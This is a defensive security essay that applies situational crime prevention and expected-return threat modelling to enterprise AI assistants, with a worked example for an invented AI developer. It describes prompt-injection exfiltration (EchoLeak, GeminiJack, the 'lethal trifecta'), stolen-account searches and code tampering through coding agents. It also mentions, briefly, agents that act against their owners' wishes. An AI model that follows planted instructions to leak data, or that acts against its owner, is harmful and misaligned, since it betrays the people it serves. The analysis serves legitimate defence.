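Few of the available counts measure insiders using an AI system to get data out, as the sales manager is doing. Palmer (2026), in *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year*, reports a 93% rise in employees' attempts to upload sensitive data to AI tools. Those employees were no doubt often trying to get their work done faster.

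The lack of cases is only weak evidence that such thefts are rare. An employee who stays within his permissions sets off few alarms, and Luo and colleagues note that organizations are reluctant to report malicious acts by their staff or discuss them with researchers. An investigator who finds merger plans in a former employee's possession may never ask whether he used an assistant to find them. Still, such thefts may be rare if most dishonest employees steal information they already work with, such as a salesman's own customer list, because they don't need an assistant to find it.

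### Effort, risk and reward in each case

| Insider | Effort | Risk | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Falls a lot if colleagues have overshared files, otherwise little | Rises if somebody reviews the records, and may fall if nobody does | Rises, because he finds more of what he could already open |
| Administrator | Falls somewhat, because employees' questions point to what matters | Changes little, and stays low if he controls the records | Rises, because he can read conversations and may be able to slant answers |
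| Provider's employee | Falls if many customers' data is in one place, unless internal controls prevent access | Unclear, because customers cannot see the controls | Rises with the number of customers and what they connect |
| Outsider with a staff account | Falls most, because he does not know the company | Rises if alarms cover the assistant, but punishment is unlikely | Rises, because he finds more before losing access |

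These ratings compare each insider's position with the same position at a company without an assistant but otherwise identical. The reductions in effort are the best supported, since they follow from what the product is designed to do. The risk ratings are much less certain because they depend on whether anyone is watching.

For the ordinary user, effort and reward change mostly because colleagues shared files too widely. If the merger site had been private, the sales manager would have learned nothing about the purchase and left a record of his questions.

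## Measures that reduce the opportunity, and whether crime moves elsewhere

An administrator could have stopped the sales manager by spending a few minutes making the merger site private. Nobody would have had to change his character or discover his plans. Situational crime prevention relies on measures like this, which make a crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, reduce provocations to commit it, or remove excuses for it. Criminologists have tested many such measures on cars, buses and shops, but very few on computers.

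*What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?*, a 2021 factsheet from the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, considered only studies that measured computer crime before and after an intervention and had a comparable control group. Only experiments with warning banners qualified. Later searches of three research databases for the 25 techniques of situational crime prevention, completed in February 2023, returned 1,788 articles. Only 53 applied the techniques to computer crime, and just two of those concerned reducing rewards. The searches used criminologists' terms, such as "harden targets", so they would have missed engineers' work on the same measures under other names. Even so, the case for using most of these measures on AI assistants is based on an analogy with ordinary crime.

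### Effort

*Crime opportunity theory* (Farrell and Tilley, 2026) reviews fifty years of research that began with a British government report on crime as opportunity. One study in that report compared London cars with and without steering column locks. Relative to other cars, theft of cars with the locks fell to about a third of its 1969 level by 1973. The number of easy-to-steal cars shrank more slowly, because older cars stayed on the road for years.

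Electronic immobilizers, which prevent the engine from starting without the right key, did even better. In the United States, thefts of cars with factory-fitted immobilizers fell by 80%, while there was no such drop for a matched group without them. Farrell and Tilley also report that in England and Wales joyriding fell faster than theft for resale or parts, which suggests that extra effort deters amateurs more than professionals. Professional theft still fell greatly, though it has risen again recently, probably because thieves have found weaknesses in the cars' electronics. Farrell and Tilley advocate opportunity theory, and this one comparison is not enough to establish their view that better security explains the entire fall in vehicle theft. But the comparison is convincing, since a change in the number of thieves would have affected both groups of cars.

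A device-bound token is the closest equivalent an assistant has to a car immobilizer. It works only with a secret key that stays on one device, so a thief who copies the token cannot use it on another computer. Malware on the employee's machine could still use it there. Short-lived tokens limit how long a thief can use them. In the batch of stolen tokens that Okta examined, most of the Anthropic ones had already expired. However, a short expiry gives little protection if the thief also has the refresh token, which can be used to get new access tokens.

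A narrow connector also adds to the attacker's effort. If the finance employee's assistant can read one folder of contracts instead of all of SharePoint, an intruder who wants the other files has to find another way to reach them.

Device-bound and short-lived tokens would not have hindered the sales manager, who was using his own account on his own laptop.

### Risk

*Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two experiments with decoy computers placed online, only some of which displayed a warning once an intruder was inside. The experiments recorded 1,058 and 3,768 intrusions. The warning did not make intruders leave at once or come back less often, but it significantly shortened their stay. This was true of both first and repeated intrusions, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance (*David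 Maimon*).

The warning had less effect on how long repeated intrusions lasted on computers with a fast internet connection. A fast connection makes a hijacked computer more useful, for example for flooding a website with traffic, so warnings may be less effective when the target is more valuable. If so, the same warning would deter fewer people from attacking an assistant that can open ten data stores than from attacking a single store. This is only a plausible extension, because the experiments varied the speed of the connection and not the value of the information.

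NSCR reports that in later experiments, some banners reduced the number of intrusions or the number of commands intruders typed, while others had no effect. The most consistent finding was that intruders stayed for less time. Shorter stays would help a company whose files take ten hours to search by hand, but would help much less if the company's assistant can find the merger plans in four questions. An attacker who automates the intrusion may never see the banner.

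Logs and alerts increase an attacker's risk of being caught if somebody acts on them, whereas banners only warn of that risk. Alerts on questions put to an assistant can produce too many false alarms, as in the earlier example, where there were 50 a day. Decoy credentials largely avoid this problem because nobody has an honest reason to use one. The company could plant one in a folder that the assistant searches. The alarm should go off only when somebody tries the credential, since an innocent question might bring up the file that contains it.

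If one in ten of the keys an intruder can reach is a decoy and he tries 20, he has an 88% chance of setting off the alarm. The studies by hrbrmstr and Dragos show that decoys catch thieves, but neither tested whether thieves who know about decoys stay away. An employee's own agent might also set off the alarm by accident if, to finish a task, it tries any key it finds.

### Reward

Bus companies reduced robberies of drivers by asking passengers for exact change and putting the money in a safe. Removing coin-operated gas and electricity meters from public housing in England gave burglars one less reason to break in. Farrell and Tilley list both among the successes of opportunity reduction. Disabling stolen phones remotely follows the same principle, since a phone that nobody can activate is worth little more than its parts.

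*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examines "booters", websites that rent out attacks, typically for $10 to $20 a month. The attacks knock a victim offline by flooding the connection with traffic. When PayPal closed accounts linked to these services, the operators switched to Bitcoin. At one large booter, only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal followed. Even so, the booter probably remained profitable until the police arrested its operators.

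Reducing the reward is the most direct response to concentration because it reverses the change that made the assistant attractive to attackers. In the ten-store example, disconnecting three stores turns the attacker's average gain into an average loss of $2,000. To get the same result through protection, the company would have to cut the attacker's chance of success from 20% to 14%. Disconnecting stores is also easier to verify, because the company can count the connected stores but can't measure an attacker's chance of success.

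Limiting what an assistant can reach also protects against people who are already inside. If the assistant isn't connected to the billing code, neither an intruder with the finance employee's password nor a colleague at her unlocked computer can use it to get that code. The limit won't deter attackers who don't know about it, but they will find less.

A spending limit is the relevant measure against thieves of computing time. Thieves with a stolen key used $600,000 of one organization's AI credits, which would have taken them 600 days under a limit of $1,000 a day.

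#### What a smaller reward costs

If the company divided its ten stores between two assistants, each would offer an attacker $100,000, and an attempt on either would lose him $10,000 on average. This assumes that breaking into one doesn't help with the other. If breaking into the first always let him open the second for another $5,000, an attempt would gain him $9,000 on average, almost as much as before the split. If both assistants used the same login, a thief who had it could get into both, as if they had never been split.

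The split also makes the assistants less useful. Ten stores form 45 pairs, and after an even split only 20 of those pairs have both stores on the same assistant. An employee whose question needs one of the other 25 pairs must ask both assistants and combine the answers herself. The company can reduce this problem by dividing the stores so that few questions need both assistants, for instance by keeping personnel files apart from code.

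Fetching extracts only when somebody asks for them would have left less to find in a break-in like the one at McKinsey, but an intruder in an employee's account could still ask for everything that employee can open. It may also make searches worse, because a live search is limited by the search function of the system that holds the files.

Deleting old conversations is a cheaper way to limit what an attacker can steal. If McKinsey had deleted its chat messages after 90 days, about 3 million would have remained instead of 46.5 million, judging by CodeWall's figures. Employees would lose answers they might want again, and investigators would lose evidence. A company can preserve some of that evidence by deleting the text but keeping a record of who used which files.

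### Provocations and excuses

Many customers of booters wrongly believe that the services are legal. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency paid for Google advertisements telling people who searched for booters that they are illegal. Attacks had grown in both Britain and the United States during 2017. Collier and colleagues found that, while the advertisements ran, attacks grew faster in the United States but almost stopped growing in Britain.

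The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds. Collier and colleagues called the reduction lasting, but *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by an overlapping team, reports that the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped. NSCR describes another experiment in which a deterrent message halved visits to a website offering barely legal pornography. In both cases the audience probably included many people who were unsure whether they were doing anything wrong. A notice will do little to stop a professional thief, who has no such doubts.

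The sales manager is more like the people these messages influenced. His excuse was that he had asked an ordinary question and the assistant had brought up the merger. A notice with that answer, saying that it draws on a confidential file and that the company records who reads the file, would make the excuse much harder to use for his next question. The notice should be rare, because employees will stop reading one that appears with every answer. It also depends on a clear rule about which files are confidential and what staff should do if they come across one.

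Measures meant to stop crime sometimes provoke it. After police closed Webstresser, a large booter, in April 2018, recorded attacks fell by about a fifth worldwide for three weeks, but attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled. Collier and colleagues attribute the increase to revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

A company can make a similar mistake with people who are leaving. It might cut off one person without warning, which creates a grievance, and leave another with full access and the opportunity to misuse it. It would do better to narrow everyone's access to confidential projects on the day they resign, explain this rule in advance, and let them keep what they need to finish their work. The sales manager would then have had no reason to feel accused, and he would not have spent his last two weeks with an assistant that could find the merger plans. None of the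 studies that met NSCR's standard tested anything like this.

### Agents and the three-part rule

An agent needs a further safeguard because it can carry out a theft for someone who never logs in. In *OpenAI Help*, a post on his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) uses the term "lethal trifecta" for a system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that make the system collect private data and send it out. The EchoLeak flaw in Copilot needed all three elements, and removing any one would have stopped the attack.

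An agent should therefore lack at least one of the three properties. Meta has a similar "rule of two", under which an agent that works without supervision should have at most two. Meta's version of the last property is broader, because it covers changing things as well as sending data out. An agent that needs all three should have a person checking what it does.

| Agent at the finance employee's company | What it goes without | What it can no longer do |
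|---|---|---|
| Answers questions about contracts and suppliers' emails | A way to send data out | Write to the supplier itself |
| Replies to suppliers' emails | Private data | Quote the terms of a contract |
| Sends customers their monthly statements | Untrusted content | Respond to what customers write back |

The rule is attractive because it does not depend on the model recognizing an attack, but it is harder to apply than it looks. A colleague's document may seem trustworthy but contain text pasted from a website, and the GeminiJack demonstration used a shared document. Ways for information to leave can also be easy to overlook, since even requesting a web page sends information to whoever runs the site. Two agents may also combine the three properties if one saves summaries of outside mail in a folder that the other, which has access to the contracts, later reads.

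The rule also does not stop an intruder who uses a stolen account. Once logged in as the finance employee, he can read the agent's answers on the screen, so he does not need the agent to send them anywhere.

OpenAI's Lockdown Mode follows similar logic. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the optional setting for organizations on 13 February, and in June the company began extending it to personal accounts and smaller businesses. It limits or turns off features that connect ChatGPT to the web or to outside services, including live web access. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT gets new security feature to fight prompt injection attacks* (2026) describes the tools as disabled "deterministically", meaning that they are off whatever the model reads. A cleverly written instruction may fool a filter that judges whether requests look suspicious, but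 it can't make the model use a tool that is turned off.

In situational prevention, this is called screening exits, as when a shop checks for unpaid goods at the door. OpenAI acknowledges that Lockdown Mode does not keep planted instructions out. They could still arrive in an uploaded file or a cached web page and make an answer wrong. Willison, an experienced observer, thinks the design looks really good, but his opinion is not based on a test. How well Lockdown Mode works depends on whether OpenAI has found every way data can get out.

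OpenAI says the mode trades usefulness for safety and is meant for people with higher security needs. An employee researching a takeover might accept that trade for an afternoon, but a company that bought an agent to deal with its suppliers would turn off much of what it paid for.

### How often crime moves

Displacement happens when a burglar who finds one house locked tries the next. The opposite is diffusion of benefits, in which locking one house also reduces crime at the unlocked house next door.

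Guerette (2009), in *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for police, reports his review with Kate Bowers of 102 evaluations of situational measures. The evaluations had all checked for displacement or diffusion, often in several ways. Displacement appeared in 26% of these checks and diffusion in 27%.

| What might change | Checks | Displacement | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
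| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Type of target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement and diffusion appeared about equally often overall because of the checks on place, which make up almost half the total. In the remaining checks, displacement appeared in 28% and diffusion in 17%. Attackers on a network can reach any place equally easily, so the less reassuring figures for target and method are more relevant to assistants.

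None of these percentages measures how much crime moved. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, displacement to other places was on average smaller than the original reduction in crime, so the measures were still worthwhile. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* advises treating the figures as a general guide, because many of the studies had weak designs. Guerette also notes that researchers may miss displacement if offenders switch to something harder to detect, such as internet fraud. A later review, *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, covered 43 studies of larger areas and also found displacement uncommon, though it concerned broader efforts at social control.

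Displacement is limited partly because switching to new places, methods or targets takes effort. Guerette explains that offenders know only some methods, dislike unfamiliar places and need time to find new targets. When Sweden introduced new identification procedures for checks, check fraud fell greatly, and researchers who looked at a range of other crimes found no sign that the fraudsters had switched to them. Career criminals and people who steal for money are more likely to move than opportunists, especially if similar targets are nearby.

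### What happened when police closed booters

The best evidence on displacement in computer crime comes from studies of booters, because researchers can count attacks from week to week. Collier and colleagues used five years of attacks recorded by a network of decoy machines, along with the running totals that booters publish of their own attacks.

In October 2016, a large hacking forum closed the section where booters advertised, and attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks. In December 2018, the FBI seized 15 web addresses and announced the arrests of three operators, and attacks fell by 32% for ten weeks. Two of the three largest booters had closed. As the market recovered, the third took about 60% of it, and some smaller ones also gained. When individual booters went offline for ordinary reasons, their customers often moved to others and the total hardly changed.

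Vu and colleagues studied a larger operation, in which police seized 49 web addresses in December 2022. More than half of the sites returned under new addresses, typically within a day, but their traffic was 80% to 90% lower than before. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but the effect lasted about six weeks at most. After police seized another 13 addresses in May 2023, all the affected booters came back, in a median of two days, and the number of attacks changed little.

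The sellers moved almost at once, while many customers took weeks to follow or gave up. These operations removed a tool from the market rather than protecting particular victims, so they are a better guide to the effects of police closing the shops that resell stolen AI access than to the effects of companies hardening their assistants. They do show that displacement online can happen within days.

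### Where attackers would go instead

If the finance employee's company hardened its assistant, an intruder with her password could still search her mail and folders by hand. In the earlier comparison, doing so turned his average gain into a loss. Guerette calls displacement benign when it leads to less harm than the original crime. The company would be better off even if every intruder switched methods.

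Attackers could also change the way they get in. Farrell and Tilley attribute the sharp fall in burglary in the early 1990s to fewer burglars forcing doors and windows. Entry through unlocked doors, with a key or by deception kept rising for a while. If an assistant resists prompt injection, attackers may similarly buy stolen logins or bribe staff. Those methods cost more per victim, so some of the attackers who now send planted text to thousands of people would probably drop out.

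Attackers would do more harm if they moved to suppliers, and Guerette calls this kind of displacement malign. If companies protected their own assistants well but left long-lived tokens with the firms that run their connectors, attackers would have more reason to repeat the Salesloft Drift theft.

Thieves of computing time would find it easiest to switch targets, since one company's AI account is as useful to them as another's. A spy who wants a particular drone design can only look for another copy, perhaps at a supplier or on an engineer's home computer. It hardly matters to a company if attackers move on to a competitor, but for a government or an AI provider with thousands of customers, that shift can cancel much of the benefit of the security measures.

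Diffusion is also possible when attackers can't see who has protection. An attacker who plants the same text for thousands of ChatGPT users doesn't know which of them have turned on Lockdown Mode. If a third have, and the mode works, his average takings fall by a third. That may make the whole campaign unprofitable, which would protect the other two-thirds as well. Decoy credentials could have the same effect if thieves come to suspect every credential they find.

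### Automated attackers

Most of Guerette's reasons why offenders stay put apply less to someone using an AI model. The model supplies knowledge of unfamiliar systems and can look for new targets while its user sleeps. A person might take weeks to learn how to attack another company's assistant after a familiar method stopped working, but an attack program of the kind the NCSC described may need only hours. Automated attackers therefore probably change targets and methods more easily than burglars do, though no published evaluation appears to have measured this.

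Automation can also reduce displacement. When one company improves its security, an attacker who already runs a program against 10,000 companies doesn't attack the other 9,999 any harder. He gets into, say, 13 companies instead of 14. Displacement requires effort that he can redirect, and a fully automated sweep may free up hardly any.

The attacker would redirect his effort later, when he decides which break-ins to pursue. If he has time to extort only three victims and one of them has little worth taking, he will probably move on to a fourth. If automation let him pursue all 14, an assistant that gave him less to steal would protect its owner without making anyone else worse off.

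## A threat model worked through

A company should choose among these measures based on what it holds and who wants it. Tarn is an AI developer invented for this example, as are all the figures about it. It has 1,000 staff, including 200 researchers. Its assistant reads their mail, documents and chat, and its coding agent can change the code repository.

A break-in at Tarn could harm people who have never dealt with the company. Someone who stole its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, could run the model immediately. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) argue that stolen training methods can in some respects be worth more than any single model, because a thief can use them on one model after another. The thief would need computers, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them. An intruder who can change code might instead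 hide a fault in a product that millions of people use. Tarn would bear only part of these losses, so it may spend less on security than everyone affected would want.

An assistant is more useful for stealing methods than weights. Weights are enormous files, and Tarn keeps them on a few guarded servers that the assistant can't access. A method may fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation, but the pieces are often scattered among the documents, code and messages that an assistant searches. Chat messages alone can reveal enough to be worth stealing. In 2023 an intruder got into a forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and took details of its AI designs, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. The systems that held the code and user data were unaffected.

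### What each account opens

The first step is to list what an intruder could reach from each kind of account.

| Account | Through the assistant | Through the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Salesperson | Their mail, customer contracts, company-wide documents and chat | Nothing |
| Researcher | Their mail, and the documents and chat of all three research projects | The whole repository, including the power to propose changes |
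| Administrator | Everyone's stored conversations and the assistant's instructions | The settings that decide which changes need approval |

The researcher's row is the most worrying because there are 200 such accounts, and each gives access to all three projects. It also resembles a real test in which rootxharsh and colleagues got from an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account to the company's internal code.

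Accounts of the same kind can still differ in how much they expose. Akamai, which sells network security, finds that exposure is concentrated among the 5% of users who have long sessions with AI tools and routinely share files with them. At Tarn that would be 50 people, and their stored conversations are a sensible place to start looking for secrets.

### Three offenders and their means

An extortion group, a state intelligence service and an engineer leaving for a rival might all want something from Tarn, but their resources differ enormously. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues published a widely used scale of attackers' "operational capacity" (OC) in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* in 2024.

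| Category | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | Amateurs |
| OC2 | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional opportunists |
| OC3 | 10 | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, and insiders |
| OC4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | The most capable states, for their top priorities |

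The extortion group and the engineer both belong in OC3. RAND puts insiders there because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a syndicate, although an insider has far less money and far more access. The state service belongs in OC4, assuming Tarn isn't one of its few top priorities.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted these definitions unchanged in July 2026, but extended the list of attack routes from 38 to 44. The new routes apply mainly to methods, such as getting a researcher to reveal them in conversation. The headcounts and budgets still reflect what skill cost in 2024. At the median cost of $168 per attempt in the UK AI Security Institute's test, an amateur's $1,000 would pay for five attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra on a hardened network, though the amateur would still need a version of the model without safeguards. The categories are now better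 treated as a historical reference than as a guide to what a given budget can buy.

### The crimes, stage by stage

A crime script for each offender shows where a guardian could step in and where Tarn has no guardian. The extortion group buys a stolen login, asks the assistant what Tarn would least like to see published, and demands money to keep it private.

| Stage | Target | Guardian | Missing guardian |
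|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a login | A salesperson's account | The provider, which can cancel the session | Anyone who checks employees' home computers |
| Find damaging material | Contracts and customer complaints | The security team | Anyone who reads the assistant's log at night |
| Copy it | The text of the files | An alarm for large downloads | Anyone who watches for many small extracts |
| Demand payment | Tarn's directors | Lawyers and police | Police with power over the group |

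The state service wants training methods, and perhaps a lasting way to influence Tarn's products.

| Stage | Target | Guardian | Missing guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a researcher | Somebody with wide access | The researcher | Anyone who advises staff on what to post about their work |
| Take over the account | The researcher's login | The login system | Anyone who would find the intruder's questions odd |
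| Collect methods | Documents and chat from three projects | The security team | A manager who limits researchers to their own project |
| Hide a change in the code | The repository | The colleague who approves changes | A reviewer with time to read everything the agent writes |

The engineer already has an account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a similar real case, in which a 2025 US indictment accused an employee of a large technology firm of uploading the firm's technical information and leaving to start a company.

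| Stage | Target | Guardian | Missing guardian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to take something | Methods a rival would value | His manager, who is also his handler | Anyone who has talked to him properly since he resigned |
| Search outside his project | The other two projects' files | The security team | A manager who closes those files to people who are leaving |
| Take the answers away | Short summaries | Whoever checks his laptop on the last day | Anyone who could stop him remembering a paragraph |
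| Use them | The rival's next model | The rival's lawyers | Anyone there who knows where the idea came from |

Tarn can do little about several of these gaps, such as foreign policing or an engineer's memory. Two others are within its control and appear in more than one script: nobody routinely reads the assistant's log, and every researcher can open every project.

### What each offender expects to gain

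With one assistant that reaches everything, the estimates for the expected-return formula are:

| Term | Extortion group | State service | Departing engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success (p) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Usable share (m) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Value reached (V) | $5 million | $200 million | $500,000 |
| Cost (c) | $100,000 | $5 million | $5,000 |
| Chance of punishment (q) | 1% | About 0 | 5% |
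| Size of punishment (S) | $1 million | – | $600,000 |
| **Expected return** | **$40,000** | **$45 million** | **$145,000** |

For the extortion group, V is the largest ransom Tarn might pay, and the group expects to collect 30% of it on average. Both outside attacks cost well within the budgets RAND gives for their categories.

The state's V has a rough basis in evidence. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" reports that from 2012 to 2023, better methods cut the computing needed for a language model of a given quality to about a third each year. A government laboratory that would have spent $300 million on computing could therefore save $200 million by stealing a year's progress. The state's m is only 0.5 because it may lack the engineers to use everything it steals, or may be about to discover some of it unaided.

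The engineer's V covers only the two projects he doesn't work on, because under any design he leaves with what he learned on his own project.

### Three designs compared

Tarn could keep the full reach and pay for strong monitoring by people who watch the log day and night and can cut off an account. Decoy credentials in the files would help them. Assume they stop 40% of the thefts that would otherwise succeed. The engineer is also punished when a theft fails this way, so his q rises from 5% to 40%.

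Alternatively, Tarn could replace the assistant with five smaller ones: one for general company material, one for finance, legal and personnel records, and one for each research project. It would also have to divide the underlying permissions and the repository in the same way. Otherwise, an intruder could search by hand for whatever an assistant couldn't retrieve. Suppose this lowers V to $2 million for the extortion group, $80 million for the state service (which attacks the most valuable project) and $50,000 for the engineer, who can still find hints about the other projects in general chat.

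In all three designs, a colleague must approve each change the coding agent proposes. The table also includes the results if monitoring stops half or twice as many thefts as assumed.

| Offender | Full reach | Monitoring stops 20% | Monitoring stops 40% | Monitoring stops 80% | Split assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion group | $40,000 | $10,000 | −$20,000 | −$80,000 | −$50,000 |
| State service | $45 million | $35 million | $25 million | $5 million | $15 million |
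| Departing engineer | $145,000 | $19,000 | −$137,000 | −$449,000 | −$17,000 |

On the original estimates, either monitoring or splitting alone deters both the extortion group and the engineer. Monitoring works much better against the engineer, since he is the only one of the three whose job and reputation Tarn can affect, while splitting works better against both outsiders. The group and the engineer are in the same category on RAND's scale, but they respond quite differently to the same measure.

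The 40% is the least certain figure, because published tests rarely include a security team that fights back, and the better design depends on it. If monitoring stops only 20% of thefts, it deters nobody, and splitting is better against all three offenders. If it stops 80%, monitoring is better against all three. Against the two outsiders, the designs are equally good at 60%.

Monitoring deters both the group and the engineer as long as it stops more than about 27% of thefts, so a company in Tarn's position needs only a rough estimate of the share it stops. Tarn could hire testers to attempt 20 realistic thefts and count how many its team stops in time. Stopping two would be a strong reason to split the assistant, whereas stopping 16 would favor monitoring.

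The state service still profits under every design. Splitting the assistant reduces the service's profit less than the table suggests, because it can afford to attack each project in turn. If the other two projects hold the remaining $120 million of value, attacking all three costs $15 million and yields an average profit of $35 million, compared with $45 million from the undivided assistant. Halving the value of Tarn's methods to the state would not deter the service either. It would lose money only if Tarn both split the assistant and stopped 80% of thefts, and even then an attack on the best project would lose just $1 million on average.

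Stronger protection would change how Tarn works. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues match a level of security to each category of attacker. Against OC4, they would disconnect the most sensitive work from outside networks, ban AI coding assistants that run on somebody else's computers, and plant false information that reveals who leaked it. Against OC5, they would add on-site living quarters. The experts they consulted mostly agreed that such measures are expensive and that serious threats exist, but disagreed about whether the protection is worth the price.

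### Where the offenders would go instead

The extortion group would probably move on to another company, which wouldn't harm Tarn. But if it had already broken in, it might look for another way to profit. Recorded Future's *Emerging Enterprise Security Risks of AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which a criminal takes over a personal-assistant service and has its agents send tailored blackmail messages to thousands of users. This is a forecast, not a reported crime, but a group that couldn't get a ransom from Tarn could try to blackmail its employees in a similar way.

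The engineer might give up on the other projects and make more use of what he remembers from his own. The state service could target Tarn's staff instead of hacking the assistant. The experts RAND consulted consistently ranked human intelligence, which includes bribery, seduction and apparently casual conversation, as the most serious threat to methods. If recruiting a researcher would return $20 million on average and attacking one project's assistant would return $15 million, the service would choose recruitment, though it might do both. Tarn would then lose the methods despite having protected its assistant. Splitting the assistant by project would at least limit what one recruit could reach.

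Staff may also get around the restrictions. Akamai finds that about 47% of workplace AI conversations take place through personal accounts. A researcher who needs three assistants to answer one question may be tempted to paste the documents into a personal chatbot. The divided permissions and the monitored log would not cover that copy. Tarn should check for this after any split, since the calculation above assumes that it doesn't happen.

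### Beside STRIDE, ATLAS and OWASP's list

Most security teams would begin with an established method such as STRIDE, which sorts threats into six categories. The security firm Bishop Fox points out in *Taking Maestro in Stride* that agents fit this scheme badly, because one agent can act as a user, a service and a data pipeline at once. The firm recommends treating agents as potential insiders. *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds a seventh category for attacks specific to AI agents.

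MITRE ATLAS is a public catalog of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, and it helps an analyst consider which of them would work here. MITRE, a nonprofit, now updates it monthly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that the latest phase of work added more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies, along with a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) finds ATLAS's coverage strongest on planted instructions and poisoned documents, the training and supply of models, and attacks that exploit trust between agents. ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalog for ordinary computer systems, also gained AI-related techniques in October (MITRE ATT&CK, *Updates*, 2026).

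OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free guidance on software security, released a list of ten risks for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives an example of most of the risks. EchoLeak illustrates the first, in which someone hijacks an agent's goal. Others include misuse of tools, abuse of identities and privileges, poisoned memory, and persuasive explanations that lead a person to approve something harmful. An analyst can check which of these risks apply to Tarn's agent.

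With any of these methods, a competent analyst would probably notice that each researcher's account gives access to too much. Working out what attackers stand to gain gives the analyst a reason to treat some findings as more urgent. It also leads the analyst to consider measures that don't fix any weakness. For example, deleting old customer complaints doesn't close any route into Tarn, but it leaves an extortion group with less material to use in threats.

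The established methods are much better at explaining how an attack would happen. Without that knowledge, p and c are guesses, so an analyst should use the catalogs before estimating the returns.

Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues (2026) come closer to an attacker's view in *MATRA*. Their method starts from what the organization wants to protect, keeps only attackers with a credible motive and a way in, and then traces the possible attacks. They apply it to a software developer whose agent answers customers' email. A dishonest customer who tries to obtain other customers' records poses a risk of 9, the top score. Running the agent's commands in an isolated environment leaves the score at 9, because the agent can still send messages. Limiting whom it can email and cleaning its outgoing links reduces the score to 3.

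Recalculating after each measure is useful because it shows that the isolation, which sounds effective, changes nothing. But MATRA includes motive only as a yes-or-no test at the start. If the developer deleted nine-tenths of the old records, the estimated damage might fall, but the customer would still be rated just as likely to attack. Under the expected-return formula, the attempt might no longer be worth his time.

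### Guesses, precision and anger

Nobody at Tarn knows what its methods are worth to a foreign government or how much of a ransom a gang expects to collect, and small errors in these estimates can matter. With monitoring at 40%, the extortion group makes a profit again if it can collect 37% of the ransom instead of 30%. With split assistants, it would have to collect 55%. Splitting is therefore the safer choice against this group, and that finding is more useful than the exact losses of $20,000 and $50,000.

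Van hamme and colleagues avoid false precision by rating likelihood and impact on deliberately coarse scales, and they admit that the ratings still rest on expert judgment. But a coarse scale would have hidden the 27% threshold, which Tarn can test.

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* objects to multiplying likelihood by impact for systems used on a massive scale. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day, so a low probability can be falsely reassuring. Microsoft would let severity decide which risks get attention and use likelihood only to shape the response. The objection applies more to Tarn's losses than to its attackers' gains, because an extortionist may well judge a crime by its average payoff. Tarn should not dismiss the risk of a hidden change to its products just because the estimated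 chance is small. The model above doesn't put a price on that crime, and a state might attempt it for non-financial reasons.

The calculation also assumes knowledge that offenders may not have. The extortion group can't see from outside that Tarn has split its assistant, and the engineer may not have heard about the monitoring. Even if he has, the survey by Luo and colleagues gives reason to doubt that the monitoring would deter him.

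Some people don't calculate. If the engineer is leaving because he feels cheated, he may want to hurt Tarn more than he wants a reward from its rival, and lowering V would make little difference. Monitoring might still stop him, or a manager who listened to his complaint.

The method also doesn't cover harm that has no offender. Van hamme and colleagues describe an agent that misunderstands a routine request and corrupts a whole table of bookings, and OWASP's tenth risk is an agent that, on its own, acts against its owner's wishes. Tarn would need a separate analysis to cover these cases.
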